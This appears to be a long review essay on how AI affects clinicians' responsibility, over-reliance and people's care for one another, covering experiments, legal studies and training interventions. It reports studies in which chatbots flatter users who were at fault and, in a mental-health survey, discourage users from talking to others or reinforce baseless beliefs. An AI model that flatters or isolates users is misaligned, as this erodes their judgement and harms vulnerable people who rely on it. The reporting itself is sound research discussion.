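The most direct test of responsibility in AI-assisted diagnosis is an online experiment in China, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026). Liu and Wu randomly assigned licensed physicians to four conditions and analysed the results of 96 of them, 24 in each condition. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult.

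For each vignette, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2). The physician could change their diagnosis if it differed from ChatGPT's, and otherwise went on to the next case.

The control group received no special instructions about responsibility. Physicians in the other three groups first read a statement about how responsibility was divided between clinicians and AI developers, and later saw prompts that reinforced it. In the full-responsibility group, physicians were solely accountable for the diagnosis. In the equal-responsibility group, they shared accountability equally with the developers. In the group with what Liu and Wu call "dynamic" responsibility, physicians saw cues about accountability specifically when they and ChatGPT disagreed.

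| Condition | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 points (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference on average. The control group may have already assumed that they were, as most of the clinicians in the interviews did. But with only 24 people per group, the results are compatible with a benefit or a harm of nine points.

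The equal split seemed to lower accuracy, but that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). There is much stronger evidence that it affected confidence. These physicians' confidence was much further from their accuracy than the control group's, and since they were right only half the time, they were almost certainly overconfident. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility led physicians to leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they didn't measure felt responsibility, so this is a guess.

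Physicians in the dynamic group got about one more case in ten right than the control group. This is the most encouraging result, but the experiment doesn't establish that responsibility caused it. The cues also drew attention to disagreements when a second look was most useful. A prompt with only the words "ChatGPT disagrees, please check again" might have worked just as well. To find out, researchers would need to compare prompts shown at the same moment, with and without a mention of responsibility.

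Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups. It is also puzzling that the dynamic group's final accuracy was 22 points higher than the equal group's, since the two groups changed their diagnoses about equally often and accuracy did not differ significantly before the physicians saw ChatGPT's advice. A recent model should do well on questions adapted from a licensing exam, and if ChatGPT was usually right, following it more often should have helped the equal group too. ChatGPT's score on the ten cases would help to show whether the equal group was accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice.

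Physicians in the dynamic group also gave themselves less credit for their diagnoses than physicians in the control and full-responsibility groups, and found the work less demanding. Credit isn't the same as responsibility, but this finding fits poorly with the idea that doctors make better decisions when they see the result as entirely their own.

Liu and Wu specified their main outcomes and analyses on a public website before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The journal's editors made an exception to its rules because they thought the risk of bias was low. Liu and Wu excluded nine of the 105 physicians they had recruited, for failing attention checks, which left exactly 24 in each of the four groups. Purely random assignment would produce such an even split only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the survey platform may have kept recruiting until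 each group was full.

Even if the result holds up, prompts that appear when the doctor and the AI disagree would miss errors that both make. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research estimating that doctors accept such "false confirmation" in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions. Liu and Wu warn that doctors who see the prompts every day may start to ignore them.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

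Few malpractice cases about clinical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer presented about 2,000 US adults with a case in which a treatment decision harmed a patient. The versions differed in whether an AI system recommended standard or unusual care, and whether the doctor followed or rejected the advice.

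When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors less harshly for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, participants were not similarly lenient towards doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care instead.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues told mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had found the abnormality than if it had missed it too. For the patient, the radiologist's mistake was the same in both cases, but the AI's finding made it look more avoidable.

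These results give doctors a legal reason to agree with AI. A radiologist who is confident that the software has marked a harmless spot may still send the woman for further tests, because a jury might one day hear about the mark. That would be over-reliance even though the radiologist never believed the software. It would be hard to prevent by teaching radiologists about AI's mistakes, since they would already know the software was probably wrong.

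Real trials may turn out differently. Mock jurors read a short summary, without hearing expert witnesses or debating the verdict, and in many countries judges decide such cases.

### The EU's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies design high-risk AI systems and how organisations use them, but it doesn't settle who pays when AI harms a patient. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

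This addresses part of Elish's concern, because a hospital can't name a doctor as overseer without giving that doctor the means to do the job. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The trial of physicians trained to use AI in Pakistan also suggests that awareness of automation bias may not be enough.

The oversight duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, which include software for triaging emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

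The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a patient can seek compensation from the manufacturer if defective AI causes an injury. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A doctor who failed to check the software's output could still be liable for negligence.

### More care or more self-protection

Greater liability might make doctors check AI more carefully, or it might only make them better at protecting themselves. Liu and Wu point out that current arrangements often place most of the liability on the individual clinician, which may encourage defensive decisions. A defensive doctor could order an unnecessary scan, refuse to use a helpful tool, or write a longer note about having considered the AI's advice, all without examining that advice more closely.

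Evidence from ordinary medicine suggests that liability increases the amount of care more than its quality. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), studied US military hospitals, where active-duty service members couldn't sue for malpractice but other patients could. Those who couldn't sue received about 5% less intensive hospital care, with no sign of worse results. However, the study measured how much treatment patients received, not how carefully doctors read scans, so it can't rule out that the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more thorough.

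The threat of a lawsuit is also remote from everyday work. Suppose that 2% of AI-drafted replies contain an error, that one error in 20 seriously harms a patient if nobody catches it, and that one such patient in 50 sues. A GP who never checked a draft would face an average of one lawsuit per 50,000 replies. At 20 replies a working day, that is about one every 11 years. A colleague who reviewed a few of the GP's replies each month would find errors much sooner.

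What people are held accountable for also affects their decisions. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, a paper about business decisions, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that accountability often leads people to try harder and decide better, but can lead to worse decisions when people try to anticipate what somebody else would prefer. Having to explain what they saw on a scan gives a radiologist a reason to look at it closely, but imagining what a future jury would prefer may lead them to just agree with the software.

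There is a good case for making developers and hospitals share liability, because they choose how to design the software, which product to buy and how much time doctors have to check it. The result for the equal-responsibility group in Liu and Wu's experiment is weaker evidence against this than it might seem, because those physicians read about the split just before they made their diagnoses. A court can divide the cost of an injury between a doctor, a hospital and a manufacturer without anyone telling the doctor beforehand that others hold half the responsibility.

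## Effects on care for others

People who fear that AI will make us less caring rely more on an argument than on data. The argument has four premises:

- Caring for someone takes a person who notices a need and answers for meeting it.
- People stay good at noticing and answering by practising.
- AI that monitors or comforts people gives others fewer occasions to practise, and less sense that anyone needs them.
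- AI can't itself answer for how well it meets a need.

If all four premises are true, people will become worse at caring for one another as AI does more of the watching and comforting, and the AI will not fully replace what they stop doing. Philosophers have mostly defended the premises about what care is. Psychologists have begun to test whether AI makes people less inclined to care.

### What care requires

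Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, draws on two of its leading writers, Joan Tronto and Eva Kittay. On his account, a carer responds to needs as they change and treats the patient as a particular person. The carer is also answerable to others for how they understood those needs and what they did about them.

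Wagner gives the example of a hospital that sends a patient home and has a chatbot ask about pain, fever and medication. The chatbot might catch a dangerous fever. But a nurse on the phone could also notice what the patient avoids mentioning, and would be accountable for ignoring it.

The chatbot can't be held responsible for anything, but the hospital can take responsibility for it by naming a nurse who reads the conversations and calls patients back. Wagner accepts AI that assists clinicians who remain responsible for care, and objects mainly to AI that replaces them. He worries that hospitals will come to treat a completed check-in as good care.

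Patients can benefit from an imitation of care. During the COVID-19 pandemic, staff placed latex gloves filled with warm water in the hands of isolated intensive care patients. Wagner describes a study in which the patients' oxygen levels rose and their blood pressure fell, though the researchers didn't compare the glove with a human hand.

Still, people seem to want emotional support to come from a person. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies about their emotional experiences. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as coming from a human.

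Human care isn't always welcome. Wagner notes that disability-rights writers have long associated "care" with paternalism and loss of control. Someone who would rather use a machine than ask a relative for help may lose nothing they value when the relative helps less.

The premise about practice owes most to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, whose *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) compares moral skills to the craft skills that workers lost when machines took over their jobs. On this view, people learn how to sit with a frightened patient by doing it, and those with fewer chances to do it will get worse at it or never learn. *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025), an essay from the University of Cape Town, gives an everyday example. Someone writing to a colleague who has hurt them must decide whether to retaliate or make peace, and imagine how the colleague will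 read the message. A person who has a chatbot write it misses that practice.

People who leave care to AI could plausibly become worse at it, but evidence of deskilling is mixed even for colonoscopy, where skill is easier to measure. People also have far more chances to practise care. A woman who lets a chatbot support one friend may still be looking after a toddler and a sick father. Moral deskilling seems more likely in tasks people rarely do, such as talking to someone who may be suicidal, and among teenagers who are still learning to care for others. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of Americans aged 13 to 17 regularly used AI as a conversation partner.

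Vallor didn't think the loss was inevitable. In an earlier paper on care robots, she argued that carers without support can become too overwhelmed to care well, so a machine that takes on some of the work could help them keep caring.

### A suicide alert that stays silent

Some health systems use software that searches patients' records for signs that they may attempt suicide. McKernan, Clayton and Walsh (2018) explain in *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* that it can pick up signs clinicians overlook, such as a patient taking melatonin, a sleep aid, when nobody has recorded a sleep problem. It can also identify people who would otherwise go unnoticed. But it misses some people who later harm themselves, and it may flag many who would not have done so.

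Suppose a man tells his GP that he is always tired, and the suicide-risk software shows no alert. The GP might be reassured and not ask him directly about suicide. A nurse who found him withdrawn might not mention it, because she assumes the software would have picked up anything serious. His sister probably doesn't know the software exists, so it can't affect how often she calls him. But McKernan and colleagues discuss systems that could alert relatives too. If she expects a message whenever he is in danger, she may worry less when none arrives.

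The absence of a suicide-risk alert can be only weak reassurance that a patient is safe. In an invented example, 50 of a health service's 10,000 patients will attempt suicide in the next three months. The software flags 500 patients, including 20 of those 50. The other 30 are among the 9,500 patients it doesn't flag. An unflagged patient's risk is therefore about 1 in 320, compared with 1 in 200 for all patients, and most of the attempts will be by unflagged patients.

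Suppose also that, without the software, somebody would notice half of the 50 patients in time. With it, somebody notices 18 of the 20 flagged patients. The total then depends on how closely people watch the rest:

| | Noticed among the 20 flagged | Noticed among the 30 not flagged | Total noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Software, and people watch the others as closely as before | 18 | 15 | 33 |
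| Software, and people notice only 30% of the others | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Software, and people notice only 20% of the others | 18 | 6 | 24 |

The software does more good than harm unless people's chance of noticing an unflagged patient falls from 50% to below about 23%. But even when people notice 30% and the total improves, they miss six patients whom somebody would have noticed before.

McKernan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody knew how patients and clinicians would react to such software. Mammography gives a rough idea of what could happen. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' detection rate fell by almost half for cancers that the software had failed to mark. The same proportional fall here would leave about 26 patients noticed, barely more than without the software. However, the AI may not have caused the whole fall, and a GP, unlike someone reading a mammogram, can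 ask the patient questions.

Someone has to decide how many patients the software will flag, and that person can be held responsible for the choice, because a lower threshold would miss fewer patients. McKernan and colleagues recommend that hospitals record the software's successes and failures and set up a panel to oversee it. They also want clinicians to be able to switch on monitoring for a patient and explain why. This would give the GP and the nurse a reason to act on their own concerns when the software hasn't flagged a patient.

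### Less empathy for people who have already talked to AI

The most direct evidence that AI makes people less inclined to care is about empathy offloading. *Go Cry to GPT* (Shastry and Gray, 2026) reports four preregistered studies in which people were more willing to leave comforting others to ChatGPT if they saw AI as capable of empathy. One study found only a correlation. In another, the researchers changed how participants saw AI, which is better evidence that this belief causes the offloading.

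In the other two studies in *Go Cry to GPT*, participants learned that someone had already received emotional support from an LLM. They became less willing to empathise with that person, tried less to see things from their point of view and offered fewer empathic responses. Shastry and Gray also report that people asked fewer empathic questions and spent less time comforting others. These results are more convincing than ratings of willingness because they concern what people did, though only in an experiment and not with their own friends.

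Doing less for someone who has already had support can be sensible. A person with limited time might reasonably prioritize comforting a friend who has talked to nobody over one who has just had a long conversation. The important comparison is between how people treat someone who has talked to an AI and how they treat someone who has talked to another human. If they hold back equally in both cases, they are responding to the support and not to AI in particular. There is more reason to worry if they hold back only after AI support, or when the person still needs them.

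AI could still reduce care overall, because chatbots are available even when good friends aren't. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* argues that people in distress will turn to LLMs to avoid imposing on friends, and that their friends will be glad to avoid uncomfortable and emotionally draining work. By this argument, the kindness that comes from exchanging empathy will then disappear, unless people use AI only to reinforce human empathy.

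That prediction goes well beyond the experiments. Friends also cook meals, look after children and drive each other to hospital, and a chatbot that offers sympathy gives them no reason to stop. But if someone tells only the chatbot their bad news, their friends won't know to offer this help.

### Automated shops and helping strangers

AI might also affect how people treat strangers. Sharon Ng, Xiaoyan Liu and Chi Hoang compared people who used automated shops, hotels and restaurants with people served by human staff. Those who used the automated services were less willing to donate to charity, volunteer or choose actions that benefited others, according to Nanyang Technological University's summary, *Could AI Be Making Us Less Kind?* (2026). They also felt less socially connected, which the researchers think explains the difference.

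The difference largely disappeared when the researchers first reminded participants of their existing relationships, when participants imagined shopping with family or friends, or when the business presented its AI as a way to make customers' lives easier. An effect that a brief reminder can remove seems more like a passing mood than a loss of the ability to care, although few shoppers receive such a reminder.

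Some participants only imagined using the service, and people who say they are willing to volunteer may not do it. The field experiments were more realistic, but donating after shopping is very different from looking after a sick neighbour. The absence of staff may also matter more than the AI, since both robots and systems without a body had the effect. If so, a vending machine without AI could have the same effect.

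Other research suggests that the design of the AI matters. *Empathetic AI Encounters* (2025) found that people gave more to charity and were more willing to volunteer after dealing with a more empathetic AI than after a less empathetic one. *The role of voice-enabled smart devices* (2026) found in four studies that shopping through these devices made people more likely to choose altruistic brands or donate at the checkout. These results are compatible with Ng, Liu and Hoang's, because a friendly AI could make people more generous than a less friendly one would, but still less generous than a human would.

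### Flattering AI and the repair of conflicts

Care also includes apologising to people one has hurt. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how apologising changes when a chatbot is sycophantic, or agrees with or flatters users too much.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 LLMs endorsed what users had done, and found that the models did so 49% more often than humans on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum members had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models endorsed the posters' actions in 51% of cases.

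The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a conflict taken from the forum and read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt they were and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

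| Flattering compared with critical AI | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 points (43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 points (21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effect on willingness to repair was much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. This may be because they knew the other person and had presumably already thought about what happened. The effect was also less clearly bad, because some of them may have been the injured party, and a person whose partner mistreats them might be right to stop apologising.

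These ratings measure intentions. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters, compared with 50% for those who had received flattering replies. Writing a letter for an experiment is closer to a real apology than giving a rating is, but it is much easier than facing an angry friend.

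The experiments had no neutral AI, so they don't show whether flattery made people less willing to repair conflicts or criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares flattering and neutral AI in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the flattering AI didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. Both results can be right, because blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise. But much of the difference in Cheng's experiments may have come from the critical AI, in which case a chatbot that challenges people could make them more considerate.

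Flattery seems to affect people similarly whether they think it comes from a human or a chatbot. In one of Cheng's experiments, believing that a human had written the reply made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. A flattering friend could therefore do the same harm, but chatbots may do more harm overall because they flatter more often and people like being flattered. Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would return to the same source of advice.

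### Weeks of confiding in a chatbot

According to an article from the Rotman School of Management, people who get used to a chatbot's tireless empathy may come to see the more restrained empathy of humans as inadequate. A single conversation can't show whether people gradually turn away from one another in this way.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that was flattering, neutral or challenging, while a control group used no AI. Those with the flattering AI ended up less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The effect was small (0.20 standard deviations), and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

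In another of the team's experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with an AI and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations). These results support the worry that friends will have fewer chances to help, though people who feel they have talked about a problem enough may simply feel better.

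*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could choose both.

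| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Preferences shifted from humans towards AI mainly among people who had personal conversations with AI, but almost three-quarters of that group would still choose a human.

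The result is less certain because the two groups differed at the start. In the table, preference for AI was already 11 percentage points higher in the group with personal topics than in the group with impersonal ones, a bigger gap than random assignment would normally produce. Dropouts and exclusions may explain the gap, because the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, but those who stayed may also have differed in how open they were to changing their minds.

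Like the ratings in Cheng's experiments, these are stated preferences. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary of OpenAI and MIT research including the same trial, reports that ChatGPT use was associated with less loneliness, but with less socialising and greater dependence on the chatbot, especially among people who used it most. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, and people who were already withdrawing from their friends may have chosen to chat with it for longer.

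Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments in which people talked for five minutes about an emotional experience, either with an AI or with a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to the stranger. Talking to a human therefore also made people keener on humans. But talking to a stranger is not much like talking to a friend, so the results are weak evidence of whether people will stop confiding in those close to them.

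The longest of these experiments lasted 28 days, so none could test the argument's ultimate prediction that members of a community will care less for one another after years of using AI. A slow change could easily be too small to detect in a month. Alternatively, people may enjoy a chatbot for a few weeks and then go back to their friends.

### People who don't want to be a burden

Many people already use chatbots for emotional support. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* cites a figure of one in three among UK citizens. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which one in five Americans aged 18 to 29 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

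Some people in serious distress turn to AI for support even though they can get care. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 202 US adults who had recently had mental health problems and had used AI for support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both.

The most common reason respondents gave for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden or worry another person (62%). Fewer said that professional help was unaffordable (31%) or not available soon enough (29%). When asked for their most important reason, 49% chose one to do with other people, such as fear of burdening them or being judged by them, and 19% chose a barrier to professional care.

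This is some of the best evidence that AI reduces people's chances to care for each other, because a friend can't respond to distress they never hear about. Only 40% of these people said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many did have someone to tell. But the survey doesn't show what they would have done without AI. Someone afraid of being a burden might have told nobody, in which case using the chatbot didn't reduce their friends' chances to help.

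Avoiding other people could also leave a harmful belief unchallenged. Varadarajan and colleagues cite a theory that people are more likely to want to die if they believe others would be better off without them. Someone who confides in a friend may discover that the friend is glad to help. A chatbot can give kind replies, but it can't show them that they aren't a burden to the people they know.

Three-quarters of the participants said their conversations with AI were often or very often helpful or a relief, and 3% said they were often or very often harmful. However, 54% had experienced at least one potentially harmful behaviour, such as a chatbot that discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced a belief with no basis in reality. Of the 21 participants who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 19 had experienced such behaviour. People with suicidal thoughts reported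 about as much benefit as the others but more harm, so an average across all users would understate the risk to the most vulnerable.

A chatbot's suggestions may affect whether people turn to someone else. Participants whose chatbots more often suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to contact someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggestions to seek professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86).

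These results are correlations. People with close friends probably mention them more often, so a chatbot has more chances to suggest calling one. The second result doesn't rule out a real benefit, and many participants already had a therapist. Removing crisis numbers from chatbots because of this result would be a mistake. But a chatbot could easily give a helpline number and also ask, "Is there anyone you could ring tonight?"

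*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on accounts from 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis and interviews with 16 experts. The users had turned to AI because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening others. The experts saw human connection as essential in a crisis. Ajmani and colleagues therefore think a chatbot should act as a bridge to other people and leave users better prepared to take a positive step, such as contacting someone.

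### AI that helps people care

The worry about friends losing practice mostly doesn't apply to someone with nobody to talk to. *In praise of empathic AI* focuses on whether AI's expressions of empathy help the people who receive them, leaving aside whether AI truly has empathy. These expressions are often good enough to help. In four studies described in *The AI empathy paradox*, people chose a human over ChatGPT to respond to them 57% to 62% of the time, but rated ChatGPT's responses as more empathetic.

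PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* reports research in which emotionally intelligent chatbots improved users' well-being but reduced their desire for offline relationships. A widow who lives alone and has lost touch with her friends might accept that for a while, but it could make it harder for her to make new friends.

AI can also help the person giving comfort. Ashish Sharma and colleagues tested this in a 2023 trial with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online peer-support network. Some volunteers received AI suggestions for making their replies more empathic as they wrote. Their replies scored about 20% higher for empathy than those written without suggestions, and the gain was about twice as large among volunteers who found it difficult to support others.

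This is almost the reverse of empathy offloading, because the volunteers still read about someone's distress and decided what to send. The AI gave them useful practice if they learned from its suggestions, but if they only accepted the wording, they might be no better at comforting a friend face to face. A follow-up without the AI would show whether they had learned.

The same tool could help a man who has no idea what to write to a bereaved colleague and would otherwise send nothing. He would miss some of the moral effort that the Cape Town essay values, but his colleague would get a message. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, suggests that physical presence and shared vulnerability may remain uniquely human parts of empathy. The man could still be present at the funeral if a chatbot helped him write the message.

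AI could also give carers more time. A daughter who has to check on her father every hour of the night may be too tired to be kind to him in the morning, and a reliable monitor could let her sleep. She might then spend more time talking to him, or visit less often because the monitor is there. Similarly, nurses might or might not spend the time AI saves them with patients. A hospital that buys AI for this purpose could check by recording how long its nurses spend at the bedside before and after introducing it.

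## Teaching limits, setting expectations and changing the workflow

Most attempts to reduce over-reliance take one of two approaches, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026). Some help people understand how reliable an AI system is, for example by showing how certain it is of an answer. Others push people to weigh the evidence for themselves. Either could make doctors more careful, but making them suspicious of all AI advice would replace over-reliance with under-reliance. A good test therefore measures whether doctors accept correct advice as well as whether they reject wrong advice.

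### General lessons about AI

A course in AI literacy covers what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and why the output may be wrong. Clinicians can learn all this without learning where a particular tool fails. A radiologist who knows that a fracture program doesn't detect dislocations has a reason to check the joint on every shoulder X-ray, which a general warning that AI makes mistakes wouldn't provide.

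General training is not enough, since the physicians in Qazi's trial had taken a 20-hour course and still scored much lower when the recommendations they received contained planted errors. About 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the course hadn't put most of them off using it. Cusacovich and colleagues do suggest that LLMs help doctors more when the doctors also receive AI-literacy training. But someone who learns to write better prompts will get better answers without necessarily getting better at spotting bad ones.

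Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) combined a lecture with practice in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*. Second-year medical students heard about AI's abilities and limits, then ranked possible diagnoses for a patient before and after consulting a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate with the chatbot and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did, so they noticed its influence but apparently couldn't tell whether it was good or bad.

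Every student in the exercise attended the lecture, so the results can't show whether it reduced the number of students whom the AI misled. But a teacher could use the results to show each of those 26 students when they gave up a better answer. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led discussion afterwards.

Many trainees have had little formal teaching about AI. *Preparing tomorrow's physicians for AI-driven healthcare* (Syeda, Alriyami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 154 medical and dental trainees in the United Arab Emirates. Although 87% picked the right definition of AI, 69% said they had only basic experience with it or none. Only 7% of invited trainees took part, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to respond. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends early teaching about AI's limits because young pathologists are the most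 vulnerable to over-reliance. The recommendation is sensible, but the paper did not test such teaching.

### Meeting the errors in training

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote it, had already reported a partial exception in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a 2008 paper with Bahner and Elepfandt. In their experiment, engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a computer aid that sounded an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis.

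All the students read that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they knew. In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, then missed two and misdiagnosed another.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
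| Students who overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

Students who had seen the aid fail in training were far less likely to make an omission error the first time it failed in the test. The second time, the other students did nearly as well, presumably because they had now seen a failure too. This training is useful because it lets people make their first mistake in a simulator instead of with a patient.

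The training didn't prevent commission errors. About three-quarters of the students in each group followed the false diagnosis. An earlier experiment by Manzey's team had found the reverse. Students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look for faults any more often when the aid reported none. To teach nurses about a sepsis alert, a hospital would therefore need to show them both a false alert and a patient with sepsis for whom no alert appeared.

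A fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Training students where to look may therefore have to include practice in interpreting what they find.

The experiment's analysis included only 23 students in a single 100-minute test, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Training may also teach too much distrust. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affected people's later behaviour more than its successes did. Nurses who saw an alert fail in two of ten training cases might think it failed that often on the ward. Trainers could avoid this by giving the true error rate along with the examples.

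A medical school could test the idea by adding wrong AI advice to an exercise like Hayden's. It would randomly assign some students to the lecture alone and others to the lecture plus the cases with wrong advice, then test everyone a few months later with both right and wrong advice.

### A traffic light for each answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published by Qazi and colleagues in June 2026, tested a different safeguard. The researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians who had AI training to diagnose six vignettes with or without the safeguard. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted.

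Physicians in the treatment group saw two additions when they opened a recommendation. The first, at the top, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. The second, below it, was a rating for that particular case, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who scored the answers didn't know which group each physician was in.

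The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the output of three LLMs from different model families. According to a copy of the trial's registration reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT was usually right 90% of the time and the three models rated a recommendation at 95%, 80% and 50%, the average would be 75% and the light would be red.

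This works only if the other models detect ChatGPT's mistakes. If all of them have learned the same outdated guideline, they may mark a wrong answer as correct, and the physician will see a reassuring colour. Suppose each of the three models misses 10% of ChatGPT's mistakes. All three will miss 1 in 1,000 mistakes if their failures are unrelated, but 1 in 10 if they always miss the same ones.

The traffic light may work less well in a clinic than it did in the trial, because people had planted the trial's errors and other LLMs could probably recognise many of them. ChatGPT's own mistakes often occur in difficult cases, which similar models are also more likely to get wrong. A better trial would test the traffic light on those mistakes.

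It's also impossible to tell which part of the safeguard helped, because physicians saw either both parts or neither. The figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't help a physician decide which of six recommendations to doubt. A high figure might make people trust wrong recommendations more. The traffic light probably accounts for most of the benefit, because it can direct attention to particular cases. To find out, researchers would need to compare four groups of physicians, shown the accuracy figure, the traffic light, both or neither.

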